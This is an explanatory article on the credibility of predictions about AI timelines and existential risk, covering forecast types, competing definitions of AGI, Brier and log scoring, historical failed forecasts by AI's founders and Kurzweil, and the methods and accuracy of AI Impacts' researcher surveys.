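# How credible are predictions about AI timelines and existential risk?

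## What is being predicted, and what would make a prediction credible?

Predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern when machines will match or surpass people at most kinds of work, and whether such machines could wipe out humanity or leave it permanently without power over its own future. Predictions of the date are about as old as the field. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 machines would reach a 30% pass rate on his test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Warnings of such a catastrophe have become prominent more recently. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

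Nobody has yet built the kind of AI whose arrival is being predicted, so forecasters can't learn as weather forecasters do, by comparing their forecasts with what happened. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, but says that no established method exists for making such judgements well. It helps to know what sort of claim a prediction makes before judging whether to believe it.

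### Four kinds of statement

News coverage tends to run together dated forecasts, company targets, conditional warnings and claims of impossibility. Different events would prove each of them wrong.

A dated forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a deadline. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), roughly the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Its latest round, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Neither HLMI arriving in 2035 nor its absence in 2060 would refute that forecast, because it gave even odds on whether HLMI would arrive by 2042. A forecast close to 0% or 100% is easier to discredit. The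 2023 round gave HLMI only a 10% chance by 2027, so an arrival before then would count heavily against it. Forecasters can also be judged on many predictions together. The same survey asked about 39 smaller tasks, such as coding a payment processing site from scratch, and many of the predicted dates fall within a decade.

A company's target states what it intends to achieve. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI will have missed the 2028 target if no such system exists by April 2028, but it controls the target's wording. By June 2026 Altman and his chief researcher were writing that by March 2028 AI systems might do "a significant fraction of our research" in tandem with people. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says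 "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026) interprets this change as a retreat from full autonomy. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the intern goal, which it described as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI therefore set the goal, defined it and judged whether it had been met. A missed target is also weaker evidence than a missed forecast, because the company may have changed its plans.

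A conditional warning is a claim about what will happen if somebody does a certain thing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares argue in a book that if laboratories build superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. To refute this outright, somebody would have to build such a system with those methods and people would have to survive. Until somebody builds one, the warning remains untested, and if it is right, nobody will be left to record that. Its premises are easier to test. One of them, as International Business Times summarizes it, is that the goals specified in training will not remain the goals that matter once a system can rewrite itself. Experiments on weaker systems could at least provide some evidence about that. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whom International Business Times also quotes, makes a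 dated forecast instead. He thinks it not unreasonable to put the odds that AI wipes out humanity in the next ten years at 10%. Ten years of survival would barely count against this forecast, since it makes survival nine times as likely as extinction.

One working machine can refute a claim that no machine will ever do a particular thing, but many such claims don't specify what the machine would fail to do. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement in a formal system that amounts to "no proof of this statement exists". Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, point out that his argument sets no limit on what a machine can accomplish, so no performance could contradict it. They draw a weaker claim from the intuition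 behind it, that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI, and engineers can check this claim. They make a similar point about a proof that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance, which seems to rule out AI but still allows for a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

### The events in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, but other writers define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance on most economically valuable work. Another definition compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and on that scale GPT-5, an OpenAI model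 of 2025, scores 57%. A third, "transformative AI", requires a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies a definition.

The AI Impacts surveys avoid the term and ask about two events they define themselves. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour arrives when, for every occupation, somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both questions exclude work for which being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Respondents in 2023 put the two events about 70 years apart, even though the definitions sound nearly identical.

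Even specialists get these definitions wrong. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft their text and people check it, say that full automation of labour requires economic deployment. The survey's wording contradicts this, though Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents read the question that way too. The RAND review also at one point defines HLMI as an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom did, as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a far lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply.

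Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The AI Impacts question covers both outcomes, as Portfolio stresses, so an answer of 10% is the combined chance of the two, not the chance of extinction alone.

Predictions can also differ in whether they concern capability, deployment or social effect. A capability exists once one system has it, perhaps only inside the company that made it. Deployment comes when people build the system into products and ordinary work. The social effect comes when productivity, employment or military power measurably changes. These dates can be far apart. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Still, as Sarma and colleagues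 observe, a computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. For existential risk, the capability date may matter most, because a dangerous system can do harm before anyone sells it.

Forecasters need resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for judging whether a prediction came true. The survey questions lack them. They call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it within a year "if they chose to", and nobody can observe what a laboratory could have done. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, which pools its users' predictions, need outcomes that can be checked, so they usually use a list of tests. Passing those tests is a narrower and easier goal than general intelligence, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those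 of surveys with broader definitions. The Metaculus forecast was about 2033 in early 2026, and some of the gap between that and 2042 may be due to the different questions.

### How to score a forecaster

Once questions have resolved, we can score the forecasts. Suppose Anna and Ben each give probabilities for the same five yes/no questions, and three of the five events happen. Anna knows that about 60% of such events happen, so she says 60% every time. Ben studies each case and says either 80% or 20%. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better.

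| Question | Outcome | Anna | Squared gap | Ben | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | happened | 60% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 2 | happened | 60% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 3 | happened | 60% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 4 | did not | 60% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.04 |
| 5 | did not | 60% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Brier score | | | 0.24 | | 0.04 |

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so Anna does only slightly better than that. Yet she is perfectly calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Exactly 60% of the things she called 60% likely happened. But her forecasts give no information about which events would happen. Ben's forecasts do, although his calibration looks worse, because everything he called 80% likely happened and nothing he called 20% likely did. Five questions are too few to show that he is poorly calibrated. Even if his probabilities were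 exactly right and the questions independent, all five would go his way about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. Using natural logarithms, Anna averages −0.67 and Ben −0.22, compared with −0.69 for the coin. If Ben had instead said 99% on question 4, where the event did not happen, his Brier score would rise to 0.23, still a little better than Anna's. His logarithmic score would fall to −1.10, worse than the coin's, because he gave the actual outcome only a 1% chance. If he had said 100%, his logarithmic score would be minus infinity. The choice between the two rules therefore depends partly on how heavily to penalize one confident mistake, which matters a good deal when the subject is catastrophe.

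None of this arithmetic applies yet to HLMI, which is a single unresolved question. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the predictions.

### Grounds for belief

That leaves indirect grounds, starting with the speaker's track record, which is different from eminence. Armstrong and colleagues compare the scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, with Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI who attacked the field's claims in 1965. Dreyfus turned out to be right about how hard the work would be, although by any reasonable measure the Dartmouth group should have been the better guide. Research on expert judgement suggests that eminence helps so little here because experts do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and predicting when AGI will arrive involves neither. A scored record on many short-term questions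 is better evidence, but it shows skill only at similar questions and cannot show that this skill extends to an unprecedented event decades away. Building such a record requires numerical forecasts, and in a post from about 2013 MIRI passes on advice from the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock to state probabilities that others can score over long periods.

A forecasting method can have a track record, as trend extrapolation does in computer chess. In 1989 David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. By MIRI's account, one of the 43 named the right year, 1997, and 29 named a later year or said never, while people who extrapolated the trend in chess programs came very close. But chess had two decades of steady progress on one scale and a clear endpoint. Trend extrapolation would deserve the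 same trust for AGI only if someone found a measure that grows predictably and showed that a certain level on it means AGI has arrived.

When a forecaster gives reasons, an outsider can find the step the forecast most depends on. Armstrong and colleagues ask, for instance, whether a forecast assumes that AI needs only "grind" (more work and computing power) or also "insight" (ideas nobody has had yet). People can often predict grind quite well. Insight is harder to predict. For example, nobody can reliably name the year in which mathematicians will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which has been open since the nineteenth century. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest asking whether a historical pattern would still appear if history were replayed. The economist Robin Hanson predicted the next great economic revolution from the spacing of earlier ones, such as farming and industry. Those dates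 could easily have shifted with a different climate or less coal in Europe, so the pattern looks more like accident than law. This kind of inspection can expose a weak argument but cannot prove that a strong one is right, because an assumption can be stated openly and still be wrong. It usually leads to a wider range of dates than the author started with.

Forecasters with no stake in the answer have one less reason to slant it, but that doesn't make them better informed. The people with the most to gain from a prediction often have the best view of unreleased systems. The kind of stake also matters. Investors who lose money if their forecast is wrong have a reason to think hard about it. People who profit when others believe a forecast don't have that reason, and Sarma and colleagues worry that people with holdings in AI companies could move prediction-market prices to influence what others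 believe. Armstrong and colleagues suggest a check for predictions by non-experts that also works for interested parties, which is to imagine that the same argument came from Warren Buffett, or from the Unabomber, and see whether it becomes more or less convincing.

Agreement among forecasting methods would be the best reason to believe a prediction if the methods were independent. Surveys, prediction markets and models built on the growth of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues take this as a strengthened signal. The signal is probably stronger, but by less than the number of methods suggests, because surveys and markets can react to the same events. AI Impacts ran its 2023 survey just after the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and markets also often move quickly after major releases, according to the RAND review. Researchers and traders were right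 to revise their forecasts together if those releases were good evidence about AGI, but they made the same mistake if the releases were misleading.

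## How did earlier predictions about AI turn out?

The founders of AI made most of the field's famous failed predictions within about fifteen years of its start. Several of these predictions circulate in versions that may be inaccurate, and the person credited with one of them denied saying it.

### The founders' deadlines

In 1955 four researchers, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, proposed a two-month study of AI by ten people at Dartmouth College. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They claimed only that a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems over a summer. Armstrong and colleagues treat the proposal as a prediction and call it very wrong, because all of these tasks proved much harder than the organisers had claimed.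 Taken literally, though, the prediction is almost impossible to score, because nobody specified what would count as a significant advance. McCarthy was disappointed. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes him as saying half a century later that "AI is harder than we thought".

The organisers had reasons for their confidence. They had often tackled complicated problems by building simple models and improving them, and computers were already doing calculations that took skilled people a long time. Nobody yet knew that understanding English would be far harder for a machine than advanced arithmetic. But the plan also assumed that intelligence needs only a tiny part of the brain's resources, since a leading computer of the day, the IBM 701, had 73,728 bits of memory. Armstrong and colleagues think this assumption was neither obviously right nor obviously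 wrong in 1955, and that the organisers should have acknowledged the uncertainty.

In a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. Simon also predicted that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" and write music that critics would find to have considerable aesthetic value. His fourth prediction was that most psychological theories would become computer programs or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) omits the last six words, which leaves a prediction that almost any psychological theory would satisfy. The full wording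 appears in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote for RAND.

Dreyfus checked progress on Newell and Simon's predictions two years before the deadline. Their chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. One expert had praised a geometry program for finding a new proof about isosceles triangles, but Dreyfus found that the proof was already known around 300 AD. Simon never disowned the predictions. In Rapaport and Simon's email exchange *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), he calls them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and says he would make them again for the same reasons. His assessment is hard to accept unless the content of the predictions matters much more than their timing.

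Simon also wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. He doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because Simon says in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But even if machines were better at everything, people would still have a comparative advantage wherever the machines' lead was smallest. The passage therefore softens Simon's forecast about employment, but not his claim about what machines would be able to do, which was wrong.

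Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation lasts 25 to 30 years, that deadline passed in the 1990s.

In the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quotes Minsky as making a more extreme prediction, that there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied having said this when he saw it in print, and later called the quotation "made up". There are other reasons to distrust the article. Darrach calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspells the name of the robot, Shakey. He also describes watching it push a block off a platform, although Bert Raphael, one of its builders, said that the team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach. Minsky later recalled thinking at the time that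 an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing that view dates from 1981. With so little evidence, it seems best not to count the 1970 quotation for or against Minsky.

In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, or until some time between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines would lead an "explosive development in science" in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine more intelligent than any person around 1994, give or take ten years. His expected wait had grown from 20 years in 1959 to 24 in 1970.

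Dreyfus thought these failures had a common pattern, in which researchers extrapolated from an early success and then ran into unexpected difficulty. He quotes Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who reviewed the early work on machine translation. Researchers had quickly solved many problems and concluded that a working system was close, but those were the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. Some of AI's founders also believed that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human intelligence. Chess programs eventually beat the world champion, but they could do little else.

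### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and computer engineer, gave graders many more predictions to assess. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge as many as they could in random order, accepting anything that had come true by 2011. Of the 531 judgements, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false", and the volunteers could not classify 11%. Counting "true" and "weakly true" together, Kurzweil's success rate was 42%. One volunteer supplied almost a third of the judgements, but giving each volunteer equal weight changed the results by only about one percentage point.

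Investigations that Kurzweil commissioned found 102 of 108 predictions correct, and 127 of 147. The different totals show how much a score depends on how the grader divides up the text, but that can hardly explain the gap between 42% and about 90%. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Kurzweil uses feedback poorly, and that his model of exponential growth in computing is more trustworthy than his personal judgement.

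They also call 42% impressive, because many of the statements were quite specific. Kurzweil predicted, for instance, that people would pool idle computers on the internet into virtual supercomputers as powerful as a human brain. The score is hard to judge without a comparison, such as the success rate of another well-informed engineer writing in 1999. Kurzweil also attached no probabilities to his statements, so nobody can calculate his Brier score or tell whether he was more confident about the ones that came true.

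### Mistakes by sceptics

Dreyfus, the most successful early critic of AI, also made mistakes. He correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and largely for the right reasons, such as the ambiguity of human language. But he also argued that digital computers might be close to their limits and that further progress on the harder problems would need "computers of an entirely different sort". By 2014, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, digital computers could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and defeat people at *Jeopardy!*, a quiz show full of wordplay.

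Predictions about chess erred in both directions. Dreyfus wrote that no program could "play even amateur chess". Five years later Darrach, an unreliable source, described one that could outplay some gifted amateurs. He thought it would probably surpass the masters in another four or five years, which was more than twenty years too early. By 1989 the error had reversed, and most respondents to David Levy's poll were too pessimistic about the machines. By about 2000, programs had also surpassed the best human players of draughts, Othello and Scrabble, which Schaeffer (2001) thinks would have seemed unlikely around 1950.

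Herbert Gelernter, who built a program that proved geometry theorems, recalled in 1960 that the dominant opinion three years earlier had been that no such program would exist by then. He added that hardly any expert would now dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in another three years. This prediction was too optimistic, as machines were not proving such theorems by 1963.

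Forecasters have continued to both overestimate and underestimate AI progress. Levermore (2023) compared progress with forecasts researchers made in 2016 and judged that it had been faster than expected in text generation and coding but slower in game playing and robotics.

### The 95 predictions and the misread column

Famous examples can't show how predictions usually turn out, so *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 AI predictions that two researchers compiled for the Singularity Institute (later MIRI). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range or the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance.

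The predicted dates varied widely, and experts commonly differed by fifty years. The most popular choice was 16 to 25 years ahead, which Armstrong and Sotala counted in 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%). One cynical explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too far off to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

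Armstrong and Sotala's most striking claim in 2012 was that expert predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Armstrong and colleagues repeated the comparison with non-experts in 2014. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) warned of errors in the analysis, and Grace (2016) explained what had gone wrong in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*.

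The public spreadsheet had no column for whether the predictor was an expert, but one of its eight columns for how the person had arrived at the prediction was headed "expert authority". Grace concluded that Armstrong and Sotala had read this heading as "is an expert". The column had 62 entries, the same as the number of experts in their paper, and both men agreed that they had made an error. The label seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on expert opinion, so an expert who supported a date with a model or an argument counted as a non-expert. The AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel were counted as non-experts, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was counted as an expert. Good and Kurzweil appeared in both groups because the collection included several statements from each.

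Armstrong then divided the predictions by who had made them.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Like futurists, people working on AGI expected human-level AI much sooner than outsiders did. Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", but he still saw a tendency to predict that it was 10 to 25 years away in every group except "others". The tendency was not very strong among other AI researchers, at 27%.

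So the claim that experts and non-experts make similar predictions is no longer supported. The correction shows that the two groups gave different answers, but not that the experts were more accurate. AGI researchers may expect AGI soon because they understand the problem better, or they may have entered the field because they already expected it soon.

The comparison with failed predictions has a separate weakness. There were only 15 of them, and a prediction could count as failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2070 could not have been included. The failed group could therefore contain only fairly short-range predictions, whatever most people believed at the time.

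### What past failures imply about current predictions

The recorded predictions are probably not a fair sample of what early AI researchers believed. This weakens a common argument for dismissing current forecasts, which is that researchers were wrong before and so are probably wrong now. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early publications on AI didn't indicate how soon their authors expected anything like HLMI, and he suspects that sceptics had less reason to write about it. Some prominent people did have doubts. At a panel discussion in 1961, after Minsky bet on what a computer might one day do, John Pierce of Bell Labs answered, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, another of the Dartmouth organisers, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

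Surveys partly avoid this problem by including people who would not have volunteered a date. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later. The first two groups were too early, but the last and largest group hasn't been wrong yet.

The database draws on a narrower range of people than its size suggests. Muehlhauser looked at an edited version with 65 forecasts by individuals, and 46 of them came from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who mostly knew one another through mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A search through different social circles might have produced quite different dates.

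AI Impacts guesses that the median prediction is around two decades too early in groups that attract optimists, and up to a decade too early because short-range predictions are more likely to be published. These rough estimates suggest that researchers as a whole were less wrong in the past than the famous quotations imply. Optimists still volunteer dates today, though, so the dates in current headlines are probably too early for the same reasons.

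The claim that experts have always said AI was twenty years away is also false. The collection contains only three forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated growth in computing power. Most researchers had become cautious by the mid-1970s. Muehlhauser thinks the boom of the early 1980s mainly concerned "expert systems", programs that captured specialist knowledge for a narrow commercial task. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, when they worried that expectations had again risen too high.

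Predicting the wrong date is also different from predicting the wrong direction. Simon's chess prediction took 40 years to come true instead of 10, so anyone who relied on it would have prepared far too early, while anyone who relied on Dreyfus's strongest claims would not have prepared at all. Which mistake is worse depends on the resources preparation requires and what happens to people who are unprepared. Still, forecasters shouldn't get much credit for being right eventually, because a prediction without a deadline can always come true later.

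A long run of failed predictions is little evidence of when AGI will arrive. Suppose someone had predicted every year since 1960 that AGI would arrive within twenty years. By the end of 2025, the first 46 predictions would have expired, all of them wrong. They would have been equally wrong whether AGI were due in 2030 or in 2130, so they give no reason to prefer either date. They do show that the forecaster can't tell whether AGI is within twenty years, so his latest prediction deserves no weight either.

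The absence of AGI so far is some evidence that it is hard to build, whatever anyone predicted. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much. It assumes that the event has the same unknown chance every year, and that every possible value of that chance was equally plausible at the start. After *n* years without the event, the probability that it also fails to happen in the next *m* years is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). If we count 70 years from the Dartmouth workshop to 2026, the chance of AGI within the next twenty years is still 1 − 71/91, or about 22%. This is not a serious forecast, because the rule ignores everything researchers have learned and the growth in computing power.

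The record of early predictions is most relevant to people who reason as the founders of AI did. Conversable Economist suggests that experts may get so excited about advances in their field that they understate the remaining difficulties. A researcher who sees an impressive demonstration today and concludes that general intelligence is a decade away could be making the same mistake. The founders' failures are weaker evidence against forecasts based on measured progress across many tasks, although those forecasts can be wrong for other reasons.

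## How accurate are surveys of AI researchers?

AI Impacts runs the longest series of surveys of AI researchers, conducted in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. On average, the 2016 respondents were roughly right about how fast AI would master a list of small tasks. Researchers' dates for human-level AI are much less reliable, because they change by decades depending on how the question is worded.

### How thousands of answers become one date

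AI Impacts invites everyone it can find who recently published at certain leading venues, rather than choosing experts by reputation. In 2016 and 2022 it used the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, which brought the list to about 20,000 people. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explained the procedure in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid respondents about $50 each and put most questions to only a random subset, which kept the survey to about 15 minutes.

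For the December 2024 round of its survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, according to Portfolio.hu. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. In *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labour |
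|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | above 15% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Portfolio.hu gives the 2022 forecast for HLMI as 2059, while Grace and colleagues give it as 2060. The difference is probably due to rounding, since Grace and colleagues also give the forecast as 37 years from 2022, or 2059.

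None of these dates is the answer of a typical respondent. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a family of smooth curves with two adjustable numbers, one for the shape and one for the scale. The fitted curve *F*ᵢ(*t*) is person *i*'s probability that HLMI arrives within *t* years. They then average the curves of all *N* respondents:

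*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *N*, where *n* = *N*

The headline date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%.

The averaged curve may reach 50% later than the middle respondent's curve. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 60%, 50% and 1%. The middle one thinks 2040 is the even-chance date, but the average is only 37%, so the combined date will be later. A gamma curve also eventually climbs to 100%, so it can't properly represent someone who thinks HLMI may never arrive. AI Impacts published its code in December 2024 along with a reanalysis of the 2023 round, so outsiders can try other curves.

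The narrow confidence band that Grace and colleagues draw around the 2023 curve indicates how precisely the sample measures the average researcher's opinion. It is narrower than in 2022 because more people answered, but respondents still disagreed widely about when HLMI would arrive.

In 2016, surveyed researchers predicted an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years, but by the 2024 survey this had fallen to 18 years. The predicted date hardly changed in the first six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. Grace and colleagues found that, among respondents asked to give a year, this shift was too large to be plausibly explained by sampling noise.

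All three revisions moved the forecast earlier. A forecaster who can foresee the next revision should make it now, so a long run of revisions to earlier dates would suggest that researchers react too slowly to progress. But three revisions, one of them by a year or two, are too few to establish this.

### Different wording, different dates

The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labour was about 70 years in 2023 and still 56 years in the latest round. This is hard to make sense of, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. AI Impacts put the two questions to separate random groups, so individual respondents weren't contradicting themselves, but random groups of this size should hold roughly the same views.

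Grace and colleagues don't know why. They point out that only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about full automation first had to estimate when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may have led them to give late dates.

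Researchers in the 2023 round also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This mildly supports the earlier date. However, the projection assumes a constant pace, and 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, while 17% said it had been faster in the first half.

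Between 2016 and 2022, respondents' forecasts for HLMI moved slightly earlier, while their forecasts for full automation moved 28 years later. If the two questions describe nearly the same event, at least one of those changes had little to do with AI.

Respondents also gave inconsistent answers to two versions of the same question. AI Impacts asks half its respondents for the year by which HLMI has a given probability, and the other half for the probability of HLMI by a given year. In 2016, the first group's median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 40 years, but the second group's median probability of HLMI within 40 years was 30%. If the two groups had the same opinions and answered consistently, the second figure would also have been 50%.

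The wording of the question still affected answers in 2023. Respondents who named years put the even-chance date 17 years ahead, at about 2040, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years ahead, at about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. The wording therefore changed the forecast more than everything researchers learned between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

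The effect is weaker for smaller tasks. Levermore checked ten of them from the 2016 survey and found that asking for a probability rather than a year led to later forecasts for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier ones for two. One of the five was writing a top-forty hit, which respondents gave even odds within ten years when asked for a year, but only a 27.5% chance over the same period when asked for a probability.

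AI Impacts keeps both wordings in every round and changes few questions, so the same distortion probably affects each round. This makes the change between rounds more trustworthy than any single date. Readers can be fairly confident that researchers now expect HLMI sooner than they did in 2016, but much less confident that they expect it in 2042.

Other answers look inconsistent too. In 2023 the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions two years after HLMI. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi calls this senseless, arguing that a machine able to do everything better than a person would already be vastly better. That goes a little too far, because HLMI requires only that machines do each task better and more cheaply, possibly by a small margin. The blogger's complaint that respondents' probabilities for various events by 2043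 are inconsistent with each other is harder to dismiss.

Near-term answers have been steadier. For the 32 tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of success moved one year earlier on average, while the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. People presumably find it easier to picture a machine that folds laundry than one that can do every job. Grace concedes in the FAQ that experts disagree so widely on many questions that individual experts must, on average, be fairly inaccurate. The average of their answers could still be accurate, which can be tested using the small tasks.

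### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

In February 2023, six and a half years after the 2016 survey, Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities checked 32 of the survey's small tasks. The survey counted a task as feasible if a laboratory could do it within a year, so he compared what the respondents had expected to be feasible after five and a half years with what AI had publicly done by February 2023. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, and estimated that the respondents had expected about 9. The table below groups the tasks by the chance that the median respondent gave them.

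| Forecast chance of being feasible after 5.5 years | Tasks | Achieved, in Levermore's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

AI achieved tasks more often when respondents had given them higher probabilities, as one would expect from good forecasts. The task given a 90% chance was winning the World Series of Poker. One of the clearest misses was the video game *Angry Birds*. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of winning at it within four years and a 90% chance within six.

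Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.21, against 0.25 for always saying 50%. He also calculated that the score would have worsened to 0.26 or 0.27 (his summary and main text differ) if the respondents had expected each task to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected each task 1.5 times sooner. He concludes that people who doubted the experts' dates should trust them slightly more.

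The score of 0.21 is weak evidence that the respondents knew which tasks would come first, because guessing the same probability for every task, anywhere between 25% and 40%, would have scored about 0.22. Guessing 31%, the actual proportion (10 of 32), would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known that proportion in 2016, so the respondents deserve credit for getting the overall pace about right.

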